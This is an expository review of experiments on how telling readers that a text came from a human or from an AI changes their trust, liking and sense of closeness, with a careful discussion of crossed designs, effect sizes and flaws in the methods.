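# Human or AI: how the label on a communicator changes trust, liking and closeness

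## What a label effect is and how experiments measure it

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that generate text. People now get health advice, dating messages and words of comfort from them, and the text often reads as if a person wrote it. Researchers in psychology, communication and human–computer interaction study how much readers' responses depend on whether they believe a person wrote the text. In a typical experiment, researchers give people the same message, tell some that a human wrote it and others that an AI did, and then measure how much the readers trust the message, like it or feel close to its author.

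These experiments vary the ontological label, which is what people are told about whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. The label may be true or false, because it is separate from the source, meaning the person or AI that actually wrote the text. It is also separate from the quality of the text. For example, researchers can present a chatbot's answer as a doctor's, whether the answer is right or wrong.

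In everyday talk, "people prefer human advice" can mean two things. It can mean that readers rate advice higher when they think a human gave it. That would be a label effect, the difference in response to the same text when it carries a human label and when it carries an AI label. It can also mean that humans write advice that readers rate higher even when they know nothing about the author. That would be a content effect, the difference in response to AI-written and human-written texts under the same label. Either effect can exist without the other, and one can favor humans while the other favors AI.

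### Why the label matters when readers cannot tell

Most readers can't recognise AI text by reading it, so a true label tells them something new and a false one can be believed. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Only two of the 24 results on text had a confidence interval entirely above 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

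That count somewhat overstates the case. Ramos calculated each interval from the number of raters, and a few studies had hardly any. Two raters of application statements picked out the AI-written ones with 97% and 99% accuracy, but an interval based on two people extends below 50% however well they do. The accuracy figures are a better guide. For texts that evaluators use to judge a writer's competence, such as personal statements, essays and manuscripts, the average weighted by sample size was 58%, which is better than chance but much too low to rely on for any single text. Accuracy looks lower in bigger samples. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites six earlier experiments with 4,600 participants who scored 50–52% on self-descriptions, and other work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

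People who use LLMs daily for their own writing do much better, according to the same survey of earlier work. They identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that gave it away. A warning may also help. In a small experiment with 21 women that Ramos includes, accuracy in recognising an AI conversation partner was 85% among those who knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI and 52% among those who did not. Label experiments can therefore underestimate the label effect, because practised or suspicious readers may disbelieve a false label.

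Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that users learn when they are dealing directly with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes an exception for cases where this is already obvious. This kind of rule changes what people know about the communicator but not the text, so any effect it has on trust is a label effect.

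### Crossing source and label

Suppose a researcher shows people a chatbot's answer and a doctor's answer, both truthfully labelled, and people trust the doctor's answer more. The text and the label changed together, so the result could come from either. A crossed design separates the two effects by varying source and label independently. It has four conditions: AI text labelled AI, AI text labelled human, human text labelled human and human text labelled AI. This requires false labels in two of the four conditions.

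Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this design in two studies of health information. They took 75 questions with answers by certified professionals from an existing dataset, had GPT-4 answer the same questions at similar length, and checked the AI answers against the human ones for relevance and harmful content. Participants then read answers labeled "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence" and rated each on a 13-item trust scale from 1 to 5. Nobody told them that some labels were false. The table gives the mean trust scores from the laboratory study and a larger online survey, and the two effects calculated from them.

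| Text and label | Lab study (40 people) | Online survey (142 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI text labelled human | 3.92 | 4.07 |
| AI text labelled AI | 3.78 | 3.87 |
| Human text labelled human | 3.67 | 4.01 |
| Human text labelled AI | 3.56 | 3.76 |
| Label effect (human label minus AI label) | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Content effect (AI text minus human text) | 0.235 | 0.085 |

The label effect is the difference in scores between labels when the text stays the same. In the lab study, AI text scored 0.14 points higher under the human label than under the AI label (3.92 against 3.78), and human text scored 0.11 points higher (3.67 against 3.56), an average of about 0.13. The content effect is the difference in scores between texts when the label stays the same. AI text scored higher than human text by 0.25 points under the human label and by 0.22 under the AI label, an average of about 0.24. So people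 trusted the AI's answers more than the human ones, but trusted both less when they were labeled as AI.

The label effect was more than twice the content effect in the survey, but in the lab the content effect was nearly twice the label effect. The standardised lab estimates have the same order (0.35 for source, 0.23 for label). Sun and colleagues nevertheless suggest, for both studies, that the label may matter more than the actual source. The most likely reason the results differ is that participants saw different comparisons. In the lab, every participant read both AI and human answers, and Sun and colleagues think that reading them side by side made the AI's advantage easier to notice. In the survey, each participant read answers from only one source but saw both labels, so the label was the only one of the two that varied for them. The studies also used different participants, and the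 lab group gave lower ratings overall. A general claim that labels outweigh content, or the reverse, would need more evidence than these two studies.

An ordinary uncrossed experiment, which compares only truthfully labelled texts, would have reached opposite conclusions in the two studies about whether people trust AI health advice. On that comparison, the lab participants trusted the AI more than the professionals, by 0.11 points, and the survey participants trusted the professionals more, by 0.14. Yet in both studies, participants trusted the AI-written text more, and the AI label reduced that trust.

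A crossed design can also show whether the label lowers ratings more for one kind of text than for the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Sun and colleagues tested for one in the lab study, estimated it at 0.03 points (p = 0.71), and called it negligible. That conclusion seems too strong for a study of 40 people. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its margin of error is roughly twice that of the average label effect from the same data, and they could easily have missed a moderate one.

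### What else changes when the label changes

The crossed design requires the two versions of a message to differ only in their label. This is simple with text, where the experimenter edits one line, but harder with voices and bodies. In *What's in a name and/or a frame?*, Westerman, Vosburg and colleagues (2024) showed participants one of four videos in which a host introduced a study. The host was either a human or a robot, and either gave a name or did not. Participants' ratings of how social and how capable the host seemed all differed between the human and the robot, but none differed according to whether the host gave a name.

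Viewers of the robot video learned that the host was a machine and also saw a different body, so this result should not be called a label effect. The ratings might reflect the category "robot", a stiff face or an unfamiliar shape, and the comparison cannot separate these. An experimenter could isolate the label effect by showing everyone the same robot and telling half of them that a person was operating it. The study still provides evidence about how people respond to real robots, including their appearance.

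A similar problem makes the content effect easy to mistake for a measure of quality. The AI and human texts being compared differ in many ways at once. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, respondents said that AI answers were simpler, better structured and easier to follow. Three of the 13 items on the trust scale are about whether the information is clearly structured, easy to understand and easy to read, so a plainly written answer scores higher on "trust" whether or not its medical content is sound. Sun and colleagues say that trust does not imply accuracy. To isolate quality, an experiment would have to vary it separately, for example by giving readers accurate and inaccurate answers from each source under each label. A content effect is also specific to one model, one prompt and one set of human writers. A newer model, or doctors with more time, could change its size or sign without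 changing the label effect.

When text labelled human scores above the same text labelled AI, the AI label may have lowered ratings below what the text would get with no label (an AI penalty), the human label may have raised them above that level (a human premium), or both. Sun and colleagues had no unlabelled condition, so their lab study can't show how much of the 0.14-point difference for AI text was penalty and how much was premium. Adding unlabelled text helps, but its readers make their own guess about the author. If most of them assume a human, the unlabelled score will be close to the human-labelled one and the gap will look like a penalty. As people come to expect AI text everywhere, the same gap could start to look like a premium, even if nobody's feelings about humans or machines have changed.

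### Trust, liking and closeness

Experiments measure several responses, and a label may change one without changing the others. Sun and colleagues use a definition of trust from earlier work: a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because one expects that person to be capable, well-meaning and principled. Liking is how appealing a person finds the message or its author. Closeness is how connected a person feels to a partner. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025) measured closeness with a common one-question scale. Participants see seven pairs of circles, with one circle in each pair marked "me" and the other "partner", and pick the pair that fits. The pairs range from barely touching to almost completely overlapping.

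Trust and closeness can occur separately. People can feel close to a friend whose medical advice they would never take. Beliefs about AI may also affect the two differently. A reader who thinks that machines know a great deal but feel nothing could trust an AI's explanation of migraine and still feel no connection to it. A result about trust in health information is therefore weak evidence about closeness in a conversation.

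Experiments still measure trust, liking and closeness mainly with questionnaires, and people's answers may reflect what they think they ought to say. To try to avoid this, Sun and colleagues recorded eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature in the lab. Some of these signals differed between labels, and models trained on gaze alone distinguished high-trust from low-trust ratings with 73% accuracy. The other signals did not correlate with trust, and their meaning is uncertain. Sun and colleagues first interpreted the higher skin temperature under AI labels as a sign of more arousal or stress, and later in the same paper as a sign of less.

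Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert differences into Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the lab study, scores within each condition had a standard deviation of about 0.62, so the label effect is 0.125 / 0.62, or d ≈ 0.2. In the survey, the standard deviation was about 0.46, which gives 0.225 / 0.46, or d ≈ 0.5. The survey's effect is less than twice the lab's in raw points but more than twice in d, because the survey ratings varied less. Both numbers are useful, since a difference of a fifth of a point on a five-point scale can count as a medium effect.

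### How a study can miss a label effect

Some theories predict that labels will have little effect. According to the media equation, for instance, people respond socially to machines that show social cues, much as they respond to other people. Evidence for such theories tends to be a null result, meaning that the two labels produce no statistically significant difference. But a study can produce a null result even when the label has an effect, for several common reasons. Szczuka and colleagues, for example, found no label effect on closeness to a dating profile's author, but they analysed 307 people instead of the planned 347, dropped 192 of their 543 recruits for misidentifying the match as human or AI, and adjusted for a rating that participants gave after seeing the label.

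The most familiar problem is having too few participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with two separate groups needs roughly 16/d² people per group, or about 25 for a large effect, 64 for a medium one and 400 for a small one. Many label effects are probably small, so an experiment with 50 people per group will usually miss them. Showing every participant both labels reduces the number needed, because each person's responses to the two labels can be compared, but participants may then work out what the experiment is about.

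Dropping participants who fail a manipulation check, a question about whether they noticed or believed the label, can bias the estimated label effect, even though a label can't affect people who didn't read it. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but the check comes afterwards, when the label may already have influenced who passes. Suppose 100 people are told that their match is an AI. Sixty don't mind and rate it 4.0, while forty dislike the idea and rate it 3.0, for an average of 3.6. If the human-label group averages 4.0, the true label effect is 0.4. Now suppose that thirty of the forty who dislike the idea lose interest, click through the remaining questions and fail the check. Without them, the AI group's average rises to 3.86, and the estimated effect shrinks to 0.14. Dropping people can also make the effect look larger, for example if those who find the text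 warm and natural don't believe the AI label and are dropped, which leaves the harshest judges in the AI group.

It is safer to analyse all participants in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, but this dilutes the effect. If a third of participants never took in the label, an effect of 0.3 among the rest becomes an average of 0.2. For everyday life, the diluted number may be closer to the truth. In *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), 101 people read 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content, and then took a surprise memory test. When participants had forgotten the specific website, the estimated probability that they still remembered whether it was an AI or a human one was 0.00 for AI websites and 0.12 for human ones. They barely remembered the specific websites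 either, so they may have ignored sources altogether. Still, an experiment that states the label prominently and then quizzes people on it probably measures a stronger effect than a small notice on a web page has on readers.

Adjusting for a rating made after the label appears can remove the effect being studied. Suppose the AI label lowers liking by 0.5 points, and each lost point of liking lowers closeness by 0.6 points. The label then lowers closeness by 0.3 points, entirely through liking. A statistical model that holds liking constant will show no effect on closeness, which is correct for the label's effect apart from liking but not for its total effect. Adjustment can also introduce bias. People who like a text despite its AI label probably differ in other ways from people who like it equally under a human label, so comparing them loses some of the comparability that random assignment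 created. Adjusting for things measured before the label appears, such as age or general attitude to AI, carries neither risk.

Even with none of these faults, a non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may also be compatible with a sizeable one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say d = 0.2, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. With 20 people per group and an observed difference of exactly zero, the interval runs from about −0.52 to 0.52, so the study can't rule out effects large enough to matter. With 150 per group it runs from about −0.19 to 0.19, and the researcher can say that any label effect is probably smaller than the chosen limit. Choosing the limit is a matter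 of judgement, and a larger limit makes equivalence easier to show, so readers should check what it was and whether the researchers fixed it before they saw the data.

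## Readers rating ready-made advice and information

In the simplest label experiments, people judge texts that were not written for them personally, such as a doctor's reply to a stranger, a news headline or advice about someone else's relationship. Researchers can show the same text to thousands of people, so they can detect small effects. In most of these experiments, an AI label lowers ratings, usually by less than half a standard deviation. The results are less consistent on which ratings fall and on whether the label affects good and bad texts equally.

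### Medical advice

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed participants four short online exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and received a reply. All three groups of participants saw the same replies, but one group read that a human physician had written them, another that an AI had, and the third that a physician and an AI had produced them together.

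In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the replies on seven-point scales. Replies labelled AI scored lower than those labelled human on empathy (d = 0.27) and reliability (d = 0.28). The label did not significantly affect how easy people found the replies to understand. A second study, with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern.

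The null result for comprehensibility is stronger than most. With 410 people per group and a t statistic below 1, the second study's 90% confidence interval lies within about ±0.19, so any effect was probably smaller than d = 0.2. The label may have had little effect on these ratings because readers can judge for themselves whether a text is easy to follow. Without medical knowledge, they can't check whether it is reliable, so they use what they know about the author. But *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* fits this explanation poorly. Students in that experiment gave exam questions labelled "ChatGPT-generated" lower marks for wording, which they could also judge for themselves. The difference was small, with all average wording scores between 5.44 and 5.82 on a seven-point scale.

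Replies labelled as the joint work of a physician and AI scored as far below the human-labelled replies as the AI-labelled ones did (d = 0.26 for empathy and 0.29 for reliability). The joint label was the only accurate one of the three, because ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a physician had edited them.

These differences may reflect the author's credentials as well as whether the author is human. The second study compared a human author who was "a licensed medical doctor" with a chatbot. People would probably also trust a doctor more than an unqualified person, so an experiment would need a third label, such as "a member of the public", to show how much of the difference comes from the author being human.

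Reis and colleagues dropped 137 people from the second study for misremembering the label. These exclusions are unlikely to explain the results, because the first study found similar effects without excluding anyone for this reason.

In the second study, participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI was involved (d of at least 0.31). At the end, they could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. In the human group, 19.3% did so, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the joint group. Neither of these two groups differed significantly from the human group. With groups of this size, a real difference of five or six percentage points between the human and AI labels could have failed to reach significance. Participants may also have saved the link more out of curiosity about a new tool than out of trust in it.

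### Headlines, and what readers think "AI-generated" means

An AI label on news gives readers less information than a doctor's name does, because it doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on the label's effect and readers' assumptions about it. The first used 16 news stories, half true and half false. For each story, some people saw the original headline and others saw one that ChatGPT had written from the same article. About 2,000 Americans rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them, on six-point scales.

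Labelling the AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.17 points compared with no label, and the same label lowered ratings of human-written headlines by 0.18 points. The effect was about the same for true and false stories. Labelling false headlines as false lowered ratings much more, by 0.56 points, so readers did not treat "AI-generated" as another word for "false".

Without labels, readers rated the AI-written headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. The label lowered the AI-written headlines' perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, which almost cancelled that advantage. Altay and Gilardi report that the label also reduced willingness to share, but for AI-written headlines this drop was not significant in either experiment alone.

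The comparison headlines had no label, so the difference counts as an AI penalty. Altay and Gilardi note that Longoni and colleagues found a drop of similar size when they compared AI-labelled headlines with human-labelled ones. If adding a human label makes little difference, most readers probably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled headline.

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, gave participants different definitions of the label, or none. The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points when participants received no definition, and by 0.08 points when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It had no significant effect when they read that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved the style, or that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources and AI had written a first draft.

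Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation when nobody tells them otherwise. Their survey results support part of this conclusion. Participants who were given no definition of the label tended to agree that it means AI wrote the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale), but they tended to disagree that it means AI chose the topic (3.29).

So some of the label's effect on news comes from readers' beliefs about how the text was made, and a sentence of explanation can remove that part of the effect. The same beliefs can't fully explain the medical results, because those readers knew that a physician had taken part and still rated the replies lower.

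### True, false and badly argued texts

The headline experiments found no difference in how an AI label affected trust in true and false claims. If the label made readers more careful, it should lower their trust in false claims more. An experiment with 433 people in China found the opposite, with the label making true posts less believable and false posts more believable.

The researchers had GPT-4 write eight social media posts about food safety and disease prevention. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that a Chinese fact-checking platform had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice saying the content had been detected as AI-generated. On a credibility scale from 1 to 5, participants rated accurate posts 0.21 points lower with the notice and false posts higher. Among people with more negative attitudes to AI, the notice lowered ratings of accurate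 posts more and raised ratings of false posts about food less.

The researchers suggest that the label makes a text look objective, which helps false claims, but also removes the sense of human expertise that supports true ones. This requires the same label to have opposite effects on posts of the same kind. A simpler possibility is that the label made readers less sure of their judgement, so they chose ratings nearer the middle of the scale. In a pretest, the researchers had kept accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so any move towards the middle would lower ratings of the accurate posts and raise ratings of the false ones. Repeating the experiment with convincing false posts could separate the two explanations. If readers are only becoming less certain, the label should lower their belief in false posts that start above the midpoint.

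Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, studied bad reasoning instead of false facts. They showed 505 Americans 32 news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is old. All the comments a participant saw had the same label: human, AI, human with AI assistance, AI with human assistance, or none. Participants rated how logical each comment was and, at the end, how much they trusted the commenter, both on five-point scales.

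| Condition | Logic rating of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Comments without a fallacy received similar ratings in all five conditions, averaging 3.84. So readers who saw the human label rated fallacious comments only about half a point lower, while those who saw the AI label rated them about 1.3 points lower. The effect on trust was also large. The reported means and F statistic imply a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the 0.76-point difference between human and AI labels is d ≈ 0.85, about three times the effect on reliability in the medical studies.

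The design probably contributed to this, because participants read instructions about the label, saw it 32 times and rated their trust only after the last comment. Nahar and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis, including people who misidentified the label, and got the same result for trust among the 415 who identified it correctly, so excluding people does not explain the effect.

The unlabelled comments scored close to the AI-labelled ones, so the human label seems to have raised ratings here, whereas the headline result suggested that the AI label lowered them. Readers may have come to expect AI text online between 2023, when the first headline experiment took place, and January 2026, when this one did. Or they may have taken the statement that a human wrote an ordinary comment as an endorsement, since websites rarely announce it. The evidence can't settle this because nobody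 has yet run the same experiment at both dates.

Nahar and colleagues think the human label encouraged people to judge more quickly. The groups with the human and human-with-AI labels finished in about 25 minutes on average, and the other groups took about 28. One of the slower groups saw no label, so it seems more likely that the human label relaxed people's scrutiny than that the AI label increased it.

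The two mixed labels may also help explain the medical results. Readers took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished them, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. They were much more lenient towards fallacies under the first label. In the second medical study, the joint label described a chatbot whose replies a doctor had revised and supplemented, so the AI wrote first. In the headline definitions that removed the penalty, the journalist made the initial decisions. Readers may care more about who was responsible for the substance than about whether a human took part.

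### Relationship advice

Readers of news and medical information mainly want to know whether it is right. Advice about a personal problem can also show understanding and concern, so readers might care more about whether its author can feel either. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) tested this in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, using two crossed experiments on advice to a friend facing a possible breakup.

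They took the 50 human-written and 50 GPT-4 texts from an earlier project that readers had found most human-like. Each participant rated five texts on five-point scales. One item asked whether they would be satisfied with the advice, as a measure of overall quality. The other three covered kinds of empathy: whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state (cognitive empathy), to experience similar emotions or situations (emotional empathy), and to be motivated to engage with the friend empathetically (motivational empathy). Each participant saw texts from both sources, all with the same label.

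In Experiment 1, texts carried a human label, an AI label or no label. The AI-written texts scored higher on overall quality (4.02 against 3.58, d = 0.41) and on cognitive and motivational empathy. The label had no effect that met the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01. Its effect on quality came fairly close (p = 0.038), with the AI label lowering the average by 0.17 points compared with the human label. All eight combinations of rating and source had their lowest average under the AI label. Unlabelled texts scored almost the same as those labelled human, which suggests a small penalty for the AI label.

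But Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they couldn't correctly recall what they had read about the authorship. The remaining groups had 268 people with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with no label. If random assignment had put about 310 people in each group, about 86% of the AI group remained, compared with 70% of the human group and half of the unlabelled group. These uneven losses make the close match between the unlabelled and human-labelled scores weaker evidence than it appears.

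In Experiment 2, the researchers dropped the unlabelled condition and made the labels more noticeable by repeating them on every page with a human or robot icon. This time 103 of 616 people failed the recall check, and the remaining groups were nearly equal, with 255 people in the AI group and 245 in the human group. Advice labelled human averaged 3.91 for quality and advice labelled AI averaged 3.60 (d = 0.26). The actual source of the advice had about twice as large an effect, with AI-written advice averaging 4.05 and human-written advice 3.46 (d = 0.53).

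The exclusions could have distorted these numbers too, but they probably did not create the label effect. If the label had no influence on the 103 people who failed the check, including them would reduce the difference in quality from 0.31 points to about 0.26.

Readers rated advice higher on emotional empathy when it was labelled as human (3.41) than when it was labelled as AI (3.08). Festor and colleagues report this as d = 0.21, although the means and standard deviations imply about 0.28. Ratings did not differ significantly between texts actually written by AI and those written by humans. The wording of the item may explain both results. Readers were asked whether the author seemed to have similar emotions or experiences, and someone who believes that machines feel nothing can give an AI a low score without thinking any less of the advice.

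The AI-written texts again scored higher on cognitive empathy (4.17 against 3.50) and motivational empathy (4.28 against 3.93). The label's effects on these two ratings (p = 0.04 and p = 0.012) did not meet the 0.01 threshold but would have met the usual 0.05.

In their abstract, Festor and colleagues describe the evidence for a bias against AI-labelled content as "limited". This fits Experiment 1 but understates Experiment 2, where the label's effect met a strict threshold for two of the four ratings and came close for the other two. They also say in their discussion that the bias appeared only for overall quality, omitting the result for emotional empathy. They present their findings as a challenge to earlier work, including the medical studies by Reis and colleagues and experiments by Rubin and colleagues in which people received replies about their own experiences. But their label effect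 on quality, 0.26, is almost the same as the 0.27 and 0.28 in the first medical study.

Their other main conclusion, that the label did not reverse the preference for AI-written advice, is better supported. If the two effects add together, AI advice labelled AI would still score about 0.28 points above human advice labelled human (0.59 minus 0.31). The design may have favoured this result, because participants could compare texts from both sources but saw only one label. Sun and colleagues used the reverse design in their survey of health answers and found that the label effect was larger than the content effect.

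The choice of texts may also have affected the results. Choosing AI advice that had already passed as human makes the comparison fairer in style, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't get text selected this way.

### Compassionate replies and dating advice

Truthful labels are closer to what people meet in practice. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in total. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. Five people whom the researchers had picked for their compassionate writing wrote the human replies in the first two experiments, and five trained crisis-line volunteers in Toronto wrote them in the last two.

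Participants who didn't know who had written the replies rated GPT-4's as more compassionate than the human ones, by 0.65 points on a five-point scale in the second experiment and 0.83 in the third. Among participants who saw truthful labels, the difference was smaller, at 0.27 and 0.38 points. In the third experiment, people chose the AI's reply as the better one 74% of the time without labels and 62% of the time with them. Participants in the fourth experiment, where every reply was labelled, also rated the AI's replies as more compassionate.

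These experiments never swapped the labels, but they still allow a rough estimate of the label effect. Without labels, the AI-written text's lead reflects only its content, apart from whatever readers guess about who wrote each text. With truthful labels, its lead equals the content effect minus the label effect. Subtracting the labelled lead from the unlabelled one gives a label effect of about 0.38 points in the second experiment (0.65 − 0.27) and 0.45 in the third (0.83 − 0.38). This doesn't show whether the labels lowered ratings of the AI replies or raised ratings of the human ones. Participants also saw the two labels side by side, which probably made the difference more noticeable than a single label would.

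The volunteers' expertise only partly matched the task. They had trained to help people over the telephone, where they can ask questions and use their voice, but the task was to write a single message to a stranger. Readers rated their replies no higher than those of the selected amateurs. This is good evidence about short written replies but little evidence about conversations with a trained listener.

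Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, first asked people whether they would prefer advice from an AI or a human on ten topics. On a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human), the average answer was 63, and for relationships it was 81. The researchers then had ChatGPT and 95 online workers write advice for a friend who found it hard to be authentic when dating. A new group of 168 people rated the ChatGPT text and one randomly chosen human text without knowing the source of either. They rated ChatGPT's advice as more effective, better and more authentic.

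In the next study, 527 people read the ChatGPT text and were told that either ChatGPT or another online worker had written it. Those told it was ChatGPT rated the text lower on effectiveness (d = 0.45), quality (d = 0.30) and authenticity (d = 0.59), and were less willing to recommend the advice to others (d = 0.33). The supposed human author was an anonymous worker with no known expertise, so a difference in credentials can't explain the effect.

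The table compares the label and content effects in these experiments. The label effects for Ovsyannikova and colleagues are the rough estimates above. Osborne and Bailey measured label effects and content effects in different groups of participants.

| Experiment and rating | Scale | Label effect (human label minus AI label) | Content effect (AI text minus human text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, Experiment 1: quality | 1–5 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
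| Festor and colleagues, Experiment 2: quality | 1–5 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Festor and colleagues, Experiment 2: emotional empathy | 1–5 | 0.33 | Not significant |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, Experiment 2: compassion | 1–5 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, Experiment 3: compassion | 1–5 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Osborne and Bailey: effectiveness | 1–7 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Osborne and Bailey: quality | 1–7 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
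| Osborne and Bailey: authenticity | 1–7 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The content effect was larger than the label effect for ratings of how good or compassionate the advice was, often about twice as large. The label effect was larger for authenticity and emotional empathy, which depend more on who the author is. The content effects depend on who the human writers were, and Osborne and Bailey compared a single four-sentence ChatGPT text with whatever online workers wrote.

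In two further studies by Osborne and Bailey, participants wrote their own advice and compared it with the same ChatGPT text. Participants who knew that ChatGPT had written the text rated it about as good as their own advice (5.60 against 5.47). A separate group thought that another worker had written it and rated it clearly better than their own (6.01 against 5.34). Both groups considered their own advice more authentic, by 1.06 points in the first group and 0.39 in the second.

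A label can also change what people think of an adviser without changing what they think of the advice. In the first studies of *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants rated advisers on personal and social problems as less competent when they knew the advisers were AI, but did not rate their recommendations lower. This conflicts with the lower quality ratings in the dating study and is a reason to check whether a question is about the text or its author.

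Researchers can only measure a label effect if they assign the label themselves. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing its source and guessed who had written it. They couldn't distinguish the AI's advice from the experts', but 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. A label effect could explain this preference, but because the clinicians chose the labels, they may instead have guessed that the advice they already liked best came from an expert.

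### Poems, stories and pictures

The largest set of experiments on identical texts used creative writing, and the effects were again modest. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing by ChatGPT. Ratings fell when participants believed that an AI had written the text or helped with it, by 6.2% on average according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*. In the first experiment, described in the *Online Appendix*, 1,342 people read a poem credited either to ChatGPT or to "a poet", and the reported statistics imply d ≈ 0.14 for enjoyment and 0.19 for creativity. In another, the penalty for creativity and enjoyment was smaller when the characters were aliens instead of humans, but none of the changes the researchers tried reduced it reliably. *Everyone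 prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and AI-written versions under true and swapped labels, and found a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards whatever carried the human label. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 images with randomly assigned labels, and the AI label lowered ratings by an average of only 0.18 points, or d = 0.51. This d can make the effect look larger than it is, and it isn't comparable with the 0.27 for medical advice, because everyone saw both labels and the calculation divides the average drop by how much the drop varied from person to person.

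### What uninvolved readers cannot show

None of these readers needed the advice they rated. Reis and colleagues asked participants to imagine being someone else, and participants couldn't ask their own questions. Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to people who receive the replies themselves, and Festor and colleagues did not measure whether their participants had any need for empathy. Distress could make the label matter more, because the person wants to know that somebody cares, or less, because they want help and the text provides it. Ratings from outsiders can't show which is more likely.

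The rating scales also measure opinions about a text or its author. A reader can recognise a reply as compassionate without feeling comforted by it. None of the experiments measured whether readers felt closer to the author.

Low ratings may not lead people to act differently either. In an experiment by Abel, 654 people began a short story labelled as human or AI work and said how much they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish it. They rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI work, but the label did not change what they offered or how long they spent reading, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. When a rating doesn't commit people to any money or work, they can use it to express a view about AI writing in general, so the score for one text may partly reflect that view.

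## People receiving replies about their own troubles

Surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. In some experiments, participants describe something from their own lives and then read a reply. They can tell whether the reply fits their situation, and they may want something from it. Most of these experiments find that an AI label makes people feel less understood and less connected to whoever replied, by a third to a half of a standard deviation. The label can also help, because people worry less about being judged by a machine.

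### Feeling heard

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports a three-stage experiment that separately varied whether a human or an AI wrote a reply and which of the two the recipient was told had written it. First, 540 people recruited online recorded a spoken description of a complex situation they faced and rated how strongly they felt each of six emotions. Their troubles ranged from losing a job to deciding whether to repair a truck or buy another. The researchers dropped 39 people who said too little, for example only one sentence.

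In the second stage, other online participants replied to about half of the descriptions, with instructions to make the person feel understood. Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, replied to the rest. The researchers asked it to respond empathetically and matched its replies to the median length of the human ones.

The original participants then returned to read their replies. The researchers told each of them that either another person or Bing Chat had written the reply, whether or not this was true. The 456 people who finished rated from 1 to 7 how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The average of these six ratings is the score for feeling heard.

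A Korean statistics course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reports a re-analysis of the published data. AI-written replies averaged 5.74 and human-written ones 5.17, a content effect of 0.57 points (d ≈ 0.41). Replies labelled human averaged 5.81 and those labelled AI 5.13, a label effect of 0.68 points (d = 0.49). The confidence intervals for the two effects overlap almost completely, so the data don't show which is larger. The AI label lowered scores about equally for AI-written (d = 0.52) and human-written replies (d = 0.51).

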